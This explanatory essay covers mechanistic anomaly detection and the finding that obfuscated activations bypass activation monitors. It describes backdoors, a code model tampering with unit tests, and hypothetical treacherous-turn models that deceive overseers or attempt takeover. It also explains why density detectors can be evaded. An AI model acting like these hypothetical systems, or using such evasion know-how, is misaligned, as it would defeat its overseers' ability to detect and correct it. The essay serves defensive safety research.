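# What Obfuscated Activations Mean for Mechanistic Anomaly Detection

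## Mechanistic anomaly detection and the finding that challenges it

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed method for supervising AI models. It flags an output if the model produced it by a mechanism that was not at work on a set of trusted inputs, on which overseers assume the model behaves normally. MAD can therefore flag an output that looks good, and it does not require anyone to fully understand the model's internal workings.

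The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, introduced the idea in its 2022 essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). Other researchers have since built detectors and tried them on language and image models. Most of these detectors read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and flag inputs whose activations look unlike those on trusted inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, lists this kind of monitoring among the methods now available. A result first published in December 2024 raised doubts about relying on activations, and there are at least four views of what it means for the strategy.

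### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond, and an AI system operates the building's equipment to stop thieves. The system is built around a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. The system searches through many sequences and executes one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

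A person can follow some action sequences, but many are too complex, leaving only the predicted footage to go on. The footage may show a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is there, or because someone tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. A search that uses only footage cannot tell these cases apart. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera at once, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

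The problem looks solvable because the predictor correctly predicts what a camera will show after somebody has tampered with it. To do this, it must in some way take the tampering into account, so the fact that people lack is somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues asked how to train a model to report such facts, and called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

MAD approaches the same problem by comparing reasons. Suppose the overseers have collected many cases in which the diamond appears on camera and they are sure it is really there. The predictions in these cases share a specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond that is consistent across several camera angles and stays the same over time. Something in the predictor's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes, has to account for that pattern. If the predictor models physics in detail,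 the account might be that cameras pick up light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. This is the "normal reason" for the diamond to appear. When the predicted footage for a new input shows a diamond, the overseers can ask whether the normal reason still applies.

If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, the footage stays the same even though the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the normal reason no longer explains the footage. The diamond seems to persist because the thief noted its appearance and made an object that reflects light in the same way. The Alignment Research Center suggests that we could plausibly define an action as not stealing the diamond if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason. This definition depends heavily on what counts as a "reason", and the Center acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate notion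 of what an explanation of a model's behaviour is.

### The detection task

In general, a MAD task starts from a function *f*, usually a neural network or a network combined with some property of its output, such as whether the predicted footage shows a diamond. The detector gets a trusted set of inputs, on which *f* is assumed to behave normally, and has to classify untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous. It gets no labelled examples of anomalies. If it did, its builders could train an ordinary classifier to separate the two classes, and the task would be much easier.

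The Alignment Research Center gives a more exact version for the case where *f* outputs a single number. Across the trusted set *D*, *f*(*x*) varies around its average, E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the difference from the average is *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]. The task is to work out how much of that difference comes from the same factors that make *f* vary across *D*, and how much comes from a factor that played no part there. The Center sketched an algorithm that would do this by comparing explanations.

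In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) consider a defender who has a model's trained weights but knows nothing about the training process or data. The defender also has a trusted set of samples on which the model is known to behave normally. For each test input, the defender must decide whether the output came from mechanisms consistent with those samples or from mechanisms absent from them. "Normal" is therefore defined entirely relative to the trusted set. The definition does not mention harm, so a useful new way of solving a problem could count as an anomaly just as sabotage would.

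MAD is less demanding than mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a network performs and how. Keenan and colleagues consider full reverse-engineering intractable for large models, but a MAD detector only has to flag that an unusual mechanism is active. Interpretability researchers can then examine that one case.

### Unusual inputs, outputs and reasons

Ordinary anomaly detection is an old industrial technique. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, in an interview with Filan (2023), describes a factory that measures its widgets and holds back any that are more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The factory does not need to know what a bad widget looks like, as long as the average widget is good. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) applies the same approach to the reasoning that leads to an output.

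This makes MAD different from a search for unusual inputs. In Xu's example, a model that learned to add two numbers in training receives numbers larger than any it has seen. If the model adds them with the same algorithm as before, a MAD detector should not flag the input, even though it is new. The detector should also flag an innocuous input if it triggers a mechanism that the model never used on trusted data.

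Looking for unusual outputs also fails, because the tampered footage in the vault example shows exactly what genuine footage would show. The Alignment Research Center gives a more everyday example, in which a language model writes a story where a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may not know the answer, or it may know the answer and have worked out that the character would not. The text could be identical in both cases, and only the computation behind it would differ.

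Inputs and reasons are hard to separate in experiments. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on models that answer correctly when a prompt contains the name "Alice" and follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". The detectors had to catch the faulty rule. In the original data, every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could do well by reacting to an unfamiliar name. The researchers created 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names and used different ones in the trusted and test sets. For the detector used in this comparison, the change made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one, so some of the earlier success had probably come from spotting unusual inputs.

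### Hidden triggers, measurement tampering and treacherous turns

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input feature that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise would not. Keenan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that outputs "airplane" both for pictures of airplanes and for any picture with a small checkerboard pattern on it. The Alignment Research Center recommends backdoors as a test bed because they create two clearly different mechanisms in one model and because researchers can easily check whether a detector worked. The detector is also given the input that contains the trigger, which the Center expects to make the task far easier than determining from the model alone whether it has a backdoor.

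Backdoors are also popular, according to Keenan and colleagues, because researchers cannot reliably obtain models that deceive people in natural settings. Backdoored models serve as substitutes, but it is an open question whether a detector that works on them would also work on the models they replace. MAD is at least intended to be broader than most backdoor detection, which, as Johnston and colleagues point out, typically assumes that the trigger is a rare codeword or pattern in the input.

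Measurement tampering means making the measurements look good without making the measured thing good. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, give the example of a code-writing model rewarded in training for passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program). The model may learn to alter the tests so that they pass. Roger and colleagues also built a version of the vault in Python, as a list containing a "Diamond" object that snippets of "protector" and "robber" code act on. Three measurements then record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one tampered case, the robber's code removes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector's code has overwritten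 the functions that report shine and print the description.

The trusted set in this benchmark contains only simple actions that never lead to tampering. Roger and colleagues have in mind a realistic situation in which people understand what a model does well enough to rule out tampering early in training, when it imitates human demonstrations. They may no longer understand its behaviour that well after it has been optimised for reward.

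In a treacherous turn, a model that behaved well in training acts against its overseers once it expects to succeed. Filan and Xu discuss a model that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and tries to take over from day 50 on. Its developers train it only up to day 40. The check gives the same result throughout training, so any full explanation of the model's good behavior has to include the fact that it always does. On day 50 the result changes, and the explanation no longer holds. A detector built on such explanations could raise an alarm then, even without information about what the model would do next.

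Filan was not sure this should count as an anomaly, since one could say the model had followed a single plan all along and only the date had changed. Xu's answer depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. Even a correct alarm might not be enough. The Alignment Research Center suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the offending input, but notes that in some high-stakes situations a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the flagged case.

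Xu hopes that measurement tampering and treacherous turns are more alike than researchers have tended to think. In both, the model no longer selects its actions by the mechanism it used in training. If they are alike in this way, one detector could cover both without testing specifically for deception or hacked sensors.

### Density detectors

In practice, engineers most often use statistics as a substitute for recognising a mechanism directly. A density detector models the distribution of activations on the trusted set and flags activations that are unlikely under that distribution. Engineers hope that a different mechanism will produce a different pattern in the activations.

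The simplest version assumes that trusted activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Johnston and colleagues, for instance, ran trusted prompts through a model, recorded the activations in each layer, and computed their mean *μ* and their covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score of a new input with activations *x* is its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the trusted mean scaled by how much trusted activations vary in each direction:

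*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

A layer with only two activations shows why the scaling matters. Suppose that on the trusted set the activations are uncorrelated, with mean (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Two new inputs with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) are then both 3 units from the mean. But the first activation often strays by 2 units on trusted data, so a value of 3 is unremarkable, and the Mahalanobis distance of (3, 0) is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. The second activation usually stays within half a unit of its mean, and the distance of (0, 3) is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. Under the detector's Gaussian model, whose density is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2), (0, 3) is about 21 million times less likely than (3, 0). A detector with an alarm threshold of, say, 3 would flag (0, 3) but not (3, 0).

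The technique is older than MAD. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) scored each new input by the Mahalanobis distance from its features inside a classifier to the closest class, using a separate mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix. Other detectors drop the Gaussian assumption. Some use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct trusted activations, and flag activations that it reconstructs poorly.

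All of these methods measure only where the activations lie and have no information about what the model does with them. In the two-activation example, an input with activations (1, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 and passes easily, regardless of which mechanism produced its output.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives two anomalous inputs scores of 6 and 1, and two normal inputs scores of 1.5 and 0.5. There are four ways to pair an anomalous input with a normal one, and the detector ranks three of them correctly (the anomalous 1 falls below the normal 1.5), so its AUROC is 0.75.

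AUROC is convenient because computing it doesn't require choosing an alarm threshold, but it can make a detector look more useful than it is when anomalies are rare. A detector that catches every anomaly and raises a false alarm on only 1% of normal outputs has an AUROC of at least 0.99. If one output in 10,000 is anomalous, that detector will raise 100 true alarms and almost 10,000 false ones per million outputs.

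A score also depends on what data the detector can use. Johnston and colleagues distinguish online detectors, which evaluate each new input using only trusted data, from offline detectors, which also use the whole unlabelled test set. The test set helps because anomalies can show up as a group. One offline method in their experiments looks for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted activations, since a cluster of anomalies would add variance in those directions.

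Offline detection suits low-stakes problems, where overseers can tolerate some failures, collect them and gradually improve the detector. Online detection suits the harder, high-stakes problem of catching bad behaviour the first time it occurs. A treacherous turn calls for online detection if a single success would be a catastrophe.

### The obfuscation finding

Density detectors are one type of activation monitor. Another is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that language models can behave harmfully while their activations look normal to state-of-the-art monitors of both types, although some probe architectures were more robust than others. Activations that look normal to a monitor while the model behaves harmfully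 are called obfuscated activations. Bailey and colleagues first posted the paper in December 2024, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

The result contradicts the hope behind density detectors, that an anomalous mechanism will be detectable in the activations. But people designed these attacks to evade detection, and a model that turned against its overseers might not have had such help. The result therefore leaves open whether such a model would be easier to catch than these attacks.

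One view is that the finding undermines the whole strategy, because if harmful behaviour can occur with normal-looking internals, searching for unusual internals offers little assurance. Another is that it affects only methods based on activation statistics, and leaves open the original plan of checking whether an explanation of the model's normal behaviour still applies. Some argue that a model's own treachery would be easier to catch than a designed attack, since no attacker would have tuned its activations to evade the detector. A fourth view is that evasion is a lesser obstacle than telling bad anomalies from harmless ones, which even a detector that nobody could evade would have to do.

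## The view that the finding undermines the strategy

The most pessimistic reading of the obfuscation finding is that it takes away the main reason for wanting MAD. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers want MAD as a safeguard against failures in which a single miss may be catastrophic.
2. A safeguard against such failures has to hold in the worst case, including when someone or something is working to defeat it.
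3. Density detectors do not hold in the worst case, because a model can behave harmfully while its activations look normal.
4. Therefore, density detectors cannot be that safeguard.

The conclusion is only about density detectors. It counts against MAD as a whole if other detectors share the weakness or do not yet work well enough to replace density detectors.

### Is a single miss too many?

Xu's account of MAD's goal supports the first premise. He told Filan that he wants MAD to give "some sort of guarantee" that the model uses the same kinds of reasoning on new inputs as in training, so that what its overseers measured in training still applies. He has in mind, for example, a system that kills everyone and hides it from every sensor, leaving nobody to improve the detector. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in a post proposing experiments on MAD, likewise compare hidden triggers to failures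 that are very rare in training and that overseers want to avoid even once in deployment.

In other uses of MAD, a missed anomaly matters less. Johnston and colleagues also present it as a way to find anomalous training signals, which developers can then investigate or discard, and missing one signal among many would usually do limited damage. The Alignment Research Center aims at the worst case in its own work, but it also welcomes pragmatic methods that work on realistic large networks, even if they would not scale indefinitely. So the first premise is true of the use that motivated MAD, but not of every use.

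### Does the safeguard have to hold in the worst case?

Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), separates several reasons for assuming the worst. One is that something is optimising against you. Having ten people review an unaligned AI's plans is not safe just because very few harmful plans would get past them, since the AI is searching for those few. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, does not optimise for dangerous models. If half of the models it might find were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk in that case depends on how common dangerous models are, not just on whether any exist.

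The same distinction applies to detectors. Suppose that 5 in every 100 treacherous models happen to have activations that look normal. If nothing selects for this property, a detector that catches the other 95 is very useful. But if an attacker can choose which model the overseers receive, the attacker will give them one of the 5. Premise 2 therefore holds only when something selects for evasion, and researchers disagree about whether anything does so in the case of a deceptive model.

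The standard in premise 2 may also be too high for any method to meet. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, used to think that studying models' internals could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that without major breakthroughs, neither this approach nor testing models from the outside will be highly reliable against superintelligence. (He suggests this means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.) If he is right, a worst-case standard for each safeguard would rule out all of them, and developers would still have to decide which to use. It seems more reasonable to apply the standard to the whole set of safeguards, though this falls short of the guarantee Xu hoped for.

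### Normal activations without a normal mechanism

Density detectors infer a model's mechanism from its activations. When a model handles an ordinary input by its normal mechanism, its activations should look normal. Unusual inputs can be exceptions, as when Xu's model adds unusually large numbers in the usual way. But a safeguard has to infer a normal mechanism from normal activations, and that inference can fail because an abnormal mechanism can also produce normal activations.

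A small invented example shows why. Suppose a model checks two sensors in the vault, a camera and a scale, and a detector reads three of the model's activations. The first is +1 if the camera shows the diamond and −1 if it does not. The second is +1 if the scale registers the diamond's weight and −1 if it does not. The third is +1 if the two sensors agree and −1 if they disagree, and the model normally computes it by comparing the other two. The trusted set contains all four possible cases in equal numbers:

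| Camera | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

The activations are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every trusted input therefore has a Mahalanobis distance of √(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.73.

Suppose the model also has a hidden trigger that sets the third activation to +1 without comparing anything. A thief uses the trigger and swaps the diamond for a lighter fake. The camera shows a diamond, the scale does not register a diamond's weight, and the activations are (+1, −1, +1). This combination never occurs in the trusted set, but its Mahalanobis distance is also 1.73, so no alarm threshold can separate it from trusted inputs. The mean and covariance matrix describe how activations vary singly and in pairs, and this anomaly is visible only in all three together.

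A more detailed density model could record which combinations of all three activations occur, and it would catch the thief. It would still miss a triggered input on which both sensors register the diamond, because the activations would be (+1, +1, +1), as on a trusted input, even though the model had skipped the comparison. No detector that reads only these three numbers could tell the two inputs apart. Reading more of the model would help, since the trigger has to affect some activation. But a large model has too many activations to record every combination, so practical detectors have to summarise them, and a summary can leave out the trigger's effect.

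A related problem is that a trained network's activations can poorly reflect what it computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one simple and one highly nonlinear. It classified new inputs perfectly by both, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the nonlinear one for only about 5%. As a result, the activations of networks that computed both features looked very similar to those of networks that computed only the simple one.

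These comparisons are between networks, whereas a MAD detector compares one network's responses to different inputs. The Mahalanobis distance also partly corrects the imbalance, because it scales each direction by its variance. Autoencoders are probably more affected by it, since they reduce their training loss mostly by reconstructing the high-variance features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has captured the model's computation, because the autoencoder may produce the same activations with a different algorithm.

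The extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted version of the result that the ordinary calculation would have reached. If a model worked this way on all inputs, its activations would be unreadable without the key, whether its mechanism was normal or not. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that practical constraints like this push learning systems towards simpler formats. They also think that analysing activations remains useful, since the features it finds easily do affect behaviour. But the analysis may be incomplete, which is all that premise 3 requires.

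An experiment by Keenan and colleagues shows that the problem can arise without deliberate evasion. They trained a small language model to answer helpfully unless a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, in which case it gave a hostile reply. The model behaved as intended on at least 97% of both kinds of prompt, but a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance. The same kind of detector reached 0.943 when the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and 0.660 on a model trained specifically to evade such detectors. Keenan and colleagues call the biography trigger a form of natural obfuscation, because the model has to infer the user's job from context. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* suggests a simple cause for failures like this. In its experiments, how well detection worked depended on how far apart the average activations for normal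 and anomalous contexts were, and in one model that followed its faulty rule, these averages were relatively close.

### Committing to a detector first

Researchers can test whether a detector works in the worst case by letting someone try to beat it. Paul Christiano proposed a version of this test in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 essay. An attacker trains a model to do a task on clean data and also to output large numbers on a second, "backdoor" dataset. The defender has to recognise inputs on which the output is large because of the backdoor. The defender must commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor, which makes the defender's task harder because the attacker can look for a backdoor that the algorithm will miss.

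Christiano wrote that confidence that the defender would reliably win would be "a meaningful update" about our ability to distinguish mechanisms within a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly suggests that developers test deployed systems against adversaries assumed to know the safeguards fully.

The obfuscation attacks amount to losses in this kind of game, because their designers knew which detectors they had to beat. By Christiano's standard, if a reliable win would raise our confidence, these losses must lower it, though not necessarily by as much.

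Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 30% chance that a family of detectors can distinguish mechanisms. If it can, they expect the defender to win half the time, since the attacker moves second and the defender may have chosen a poor detector from the family. If it cannot, they expect the defender to win only 5% of the time. A win would raise their estimate from 30% to about 81%, and a loss would lower it to about 18%. A second, independent loss would lower it to about 11%. Real losses are less independent, because many detectors read the same activations and may fail for the same reason.

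Keenan and colleagues regard the weakness as common to all latent-space methods, meaning all methods that read activations. This extends premise 3 well beyond density detectors. But methods differ in how badly they fail. TED, a detector that uses topological features of the activations, still had an AUROC of 0.910 on the model trained for evasion. Repeated losses are some evidence that no activation-based detector could ever win the game, but establishing this would take a formal impossibility result.

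### Hidden triggers have real adversaries

The finding applies most directly to hidden triggers, because a person plants them. Someone who poisons training data or publishes a tampered model can first read the research on detectors and test the model against them. A company that downloads the model may know nothing about its training. For these triggers, premise 2 does not depend on assumptions about what AI systems might want. An activation detector that a determined attacker can evade should not be the only defence against hidden triggers.

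The inference from there to a treacherous turn is weaker. Jenner and colleagues point out that in a typical backdoor experiment, researchers train the model to behave badly when it encounters the trigger, whereas the main worry about a scheming model is that it would behave badly without having done so in training. Further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it would make little sense against a treacherous turn, because the trusted data is just the ordinary training data, on which the model already behaves well. They suggest that detecting adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered to cause mistakes) might be a better proxy in this respect.

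### What a weak detector can still do

Jenner and colleagues had anticipated attacks on MAD detectors before Jenner co-wrote the obfuscation paper. They described these attacks as "conservative tests", many of which would probably be harder to withstand than some applications require. A detector that failed such a test might still be good enough where nobody is attacking it. This is a fair reply for those applications, but it doesn't help where an attacker exists or where one undetected failure would be too many.

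Another reply is that a detector can be useful without being the final safeguard. Nanda argues that imperfect internal signals can add to other defences if they fail in different cases. Keenan and colleagues propose using an activation monitor that needs little compute, with a low alarm threshold, to pick out candidates for a more compute-intensive detector to check.

Researchers have already built similar arrangements with probes, although these learn from labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who combined a probe with a language-model classifier. The combination achieved most of the classifier's performance and cost little more than the probe alone. The system in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) runs probes on every interaction and sends the uncertain cases, whose scores are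 closest to the median, to a more expensive classifier. This saves money, but an interaction that the probe scored as clearly harmless would never get a second check.

Suppose that 100 of a model's next million outputs are anomalous, and its overseers can examine only 10,000. If they choose at random, they should expect to find one anomaly. If they examine the 10,000 outputs that a weak detector scores highest, and these include 30% of the anomalies, they will find 30. But an attacker who can keep anomalous outputs out of the top 10,000 would reduce that number to zero, which is worse than choosing at random. The overseers could guard against this by choosing half of the outputs they examine at random. Each anomalous output would then have at least a 0.5% chance of being examined, which is useful against a failure that happens often but offers almost no protection against one that needs to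 happen only once to cause harm.

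## The view that only activation statistics are affected

The obfuscation finding is about detectors that read activations. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed MAD, it planned to check whether the explanation of a model's behaviour on trusted inputs still accounts for its behaviour on a new one. If researchers could do this, normal-looking activations would not be enough for a model to pass the check. On this view, the finding counts against activation-based detectors, a popular substitute for ARC's plan, but not against the plan itself.

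One of ARC's variations on the vault example shows the difference. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom replica, so that no measurement of the atoms could distinguish the vault before the theft from the vault after it. The arrangement of atoms in a diamond normally stays the same because it withstands small disturbances. Here it stayed the same because the robber engineered an enormous disturbance to leave it unchanged, so the normal explanation does not apply. Obfuscated activations similarly match normal ones but come about in a different way.

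The same goes for the invented model whose third activation records whether a camera and a scale agree. The normal explanation for that activation is that the model compared the two sensors. This explanation fails when the thief's trigger sets the activation to +1 although the sensors disagree, because the comparison would have given −1. If the trigger sets it to +1 when both sensors register the diamond, the comparison would have given the same value, so checking only the value would reveal nothing wrong. To catch this case, the explanation has to cover how the model produced the value, which depends on the weights.

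### Three candidates for an explanation

ARC has mostly worked on heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent unless there is a specific reason not to. Unlike a proof, it can be overturned by a consideration it left out. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near *n* is prime with probability about 1/ln *n*. If the primality of *n* and of *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln *n*)². The sum of these probabilities over all *n* is infinite, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. The estimate is crude because it ignores that *n* and *n* + 2 are always both odd or both even, but a better argument can account for this.

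The same reasoning can apply to a model's predictions. Suppose the diamond is in the vault in half of all situations, and the camera and the scale each register it half the time. If the two were independent, both would register it in a quarter of situations, but the model predicts that both will in half. Both readings depend on whether the diamond is there, which explains the excess. This explanation does not cover a new input that makes both sensors register a diamond for some other reason.

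A second candidate is causal scrubbing, developed by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Researchers first state a hypothesis about which features of the input each part of a network depends on. They then replace activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. If the model's behaviour stays the same, the hypothesis captures what matters for that behaviour.

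In the sensor model, the hypothesis might be that the third activation depends only on whether the sensors agree. Researchers could then replace that activation with its value on any trusted input that is the same in this respect. The replacement changes nothing on trusted inputs, but on the thief's input, where the sensors disagree, it changes the activation from +1 to −1. If the model's output changes as a result, a detector could treat that change as an anomaly. ARC considered causal scrubbing a plausible alternative to heuristic arguments and expected both to run into similar difficulties.

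A third candidate is a partial circuit, a subset of the network's parts that is enough to reproduce the behaviour on the trusted set. Interpretability researchers usually also label each part with its function, but a detector does not need the labels. It can switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the output on a new input changes. If it does, the output depended on parts that were not needed on trusted inputs.

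These explanations don't have to make sense to a person. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because only an algorithm will use it.

Knowing which parts of a network are active may not be enough to catch a treacherous turn, however. ARC imagines a model that predicts videos but whose goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. In training, it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive. In deployment, it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network may be active both times, because the model uses the same knowledge of the world, but its outputs vary for different reasons. In training, its decision to be honest stays fixed and its outputs vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, whereas in deployment they vary with its strategy. ARC hopes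 that an explanation of the variation in training would not account for the variation in deployment.

### Christiano's algorithm

A real network probably has many reasons for any one behaviour, and some of them may be bad even if the trusted set contains no tampering, because the model may still give tampering some probability when it makes its predictions. In an appendix to ARC's 2022 essay, Christiano sketches an algorithm for this case. It assumes that the bad reasons together account for very little of the behaviour on trusted data, but nobody has to know which reasons are bad.

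1. Find an explanation *π* of the behaviour on trusted data, for example of why the model so often predicts that the diamond will appear safe.
2. Choose a number *ε* that is larger than the share of the behaviour that bad reasons account for.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning every selection of some mechanisms from *π* that ignores the rest. Keep each one that accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the behaviour. Christiano calls these "plausibly good".
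4. Given a new input on which the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe, work out how much of that prediction each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. The lowest of these amounts is the input's score, and a low score indicates an anomaly.

If *p*(*S*) is the share of the trusted behaviour that a sub-explanation *S* accounts for, and *e*(*S*, *x*) is the fraction of the prediction on input *x* that it accounts for, then

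score(*x*) = min *e*(*S*, *x*), taken over all *S* ⊆ *π* with *p*(*S*) ≥ 1 − *ε*

Taking the minimum makes the algorithm cautious. The overseers do not know which of the plausibly good sub-explanations contains only good reasons, so they trust a prediction only if all of these sub-explanations account for it.

Suppose the diamond can appear safe in three ways. Nobody tries to steal it (0.90 of the behaviour), somebody tries and the system stops them (0.0999), or somebody tampers with the sensors (0.0001). The overseers are confident that bad reasons account for less than one part in a thousand, so they choose *ε* = 0.001. A sub-explanation must then account for at least 0.999 of the behaviour.

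| Reasons kept | Share of behaviour | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, theft stopped, tampering | 1.0000 | Yes |
| No theft, theft stopped | 0.9999 | Yes |
| No theft, tampering | 0.9001 | No |
| Theft stopped, tampering | 0.1000 | No |

A single reason accounts for at most 0.90, so no sub-explanation with just one reason qualifies. Suppose that on a new input the diamond appears safe only because of tampering. The first sub-explanation in the table accounts for this completely, but the second does not account for it at all, so the score is 0 and the detector flags the input. If the system instead stops a theft, both plausibly good sub-explanations account for the result, so the score is 1 and the detector does not flag the input.

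If *ε* were below 0.0001, leaving out tampering would remove too much of the behaviour, so only the full explanation would qualify and the detector would miss tampering. If *ε* were 0.0999 or more, the overseers could also leave out stopped thefts, and the detector would flag those too. The range between these values is wide because stopped thefts are about a thousand times as common as tampering. If the two were equally common, no value of *ε* would separate them. If the trusted data included no attempted thefts, the detector could flag a good defence.

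Christiano points out that false alarms can occur even on familiar inputs. For example, if *ε* is one in a billion and the diamond's apparent safety is due to a billion equally important factors, any one of them can be left out, so the algorithm cannot distinguish that factor from tampering. He thinks this problem can be managed by making *ε* smaller or by having the AI system choose plans whose reasons follow the normal distribution more closely.

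The algorithm also depends on what counts as a sub-explanation. In the example, a sub-explanation that leaves out one stopped theft has to leave out all of them, and so loses 9.99% of the behaviour. If sub-explanations could pick out individual cases, one of them could be "all three reasons, except on this input". For an input that resembles one of a million trusted cases, this would still account for about 0.999999 of the trusted behaviour, so it would be plausibly good. But it would account for none of the prediction on the input itself, so the input would score 0. Such a sub-explanation could be made for every input, so the detector would flag everything. Christiano therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like choosing terms from a sum, and not like training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily.

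### Can anyone find the explanations?

The algorithm's first step is to find an explanation, and nobody has a method that does this for large models. Christiano wrote in ARC's essay that there was a good chance that no plan would make this possible. He was still optimistic, partly because the known hard cases seemed to be ones in which no other approach to eliciting latent knowledge would work either. In those cases, training by gradient descent could not produce a way to report that knowledge, even with correct labels. This is a reason not to prefer a rival approach, but it does not make the explanations easier to find.

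Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is more pessimistic. His main worry is that some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. If GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in American history, and the model contains only a fact it learned from its training data. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it can take anything as given, it could include "the model behaves nicely when asked to", and would then not help detect a treacherous turn.

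Explaining too much would also be a problem. Matolcsi imagines a model that knows apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but does not know that gravity connects them. A search for the best explanation might use its resources to rediscover Newton's theory, which played no part in the model's reasoning, and run out before it reached any deception.

A further difficulty is that people often explain events by somebody's goals. For example, a shop has food because the staff are competent and their job is to stock it. The vault could be explained the same way, by saying that the AI system's goal is to make the cameras show a diamond and that it is good at its job. This explanation fits tampering as well as it fits honest protection, so it can't distinguish the two. Matolcsi doubts that explanations can avoid appealing to goals altogether, since AI systems may hire people or build other systems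 to do part of the work.

In 2026, a member of ARC replied to Matolcsi's post that the plan had become clearer. ARC no longer accepts unexplained facts about pure computation. For instance, it should be possible to work out from the network how much less likely a chess model is to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, and more accurately than by playing out many games. Only facts about the outside world, which the model learned from data, may go unexplained, and ARC wants these to be as simple as possible. "Obama" following "Barack" is simple, but the claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, which gives ARC a principled reason not to accept good behaviour as a basic fact. The task is also larger, since ARC now has to explain everything the network computes.

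### Active features and active mechanisms

Current interpretability tools mostly break activations down into features, such as a direction that represents the presence of a diamond. They don't show what activated a feature, which is what MAD needs. A genuine camera reading and a hidden trigger could both activate the diamond feature, so a detector that uses features would miss the difference for the same reason as one that uses raw activations.

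*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that researchers have found a lot of structure in networks' intermediate representations but have made little progress in understanding how the weights compute with them. Some methods model the step from one layer to the next by fitting simpler functions to it. But these functions have a different form from the network's own, so it is hard to relate them to the weights or to predict how the network will behave on other kinds of input. The difficulty of prediction is the more serious problem for MAD, because a detector has to judge inputs unlike those that researchers have studied.

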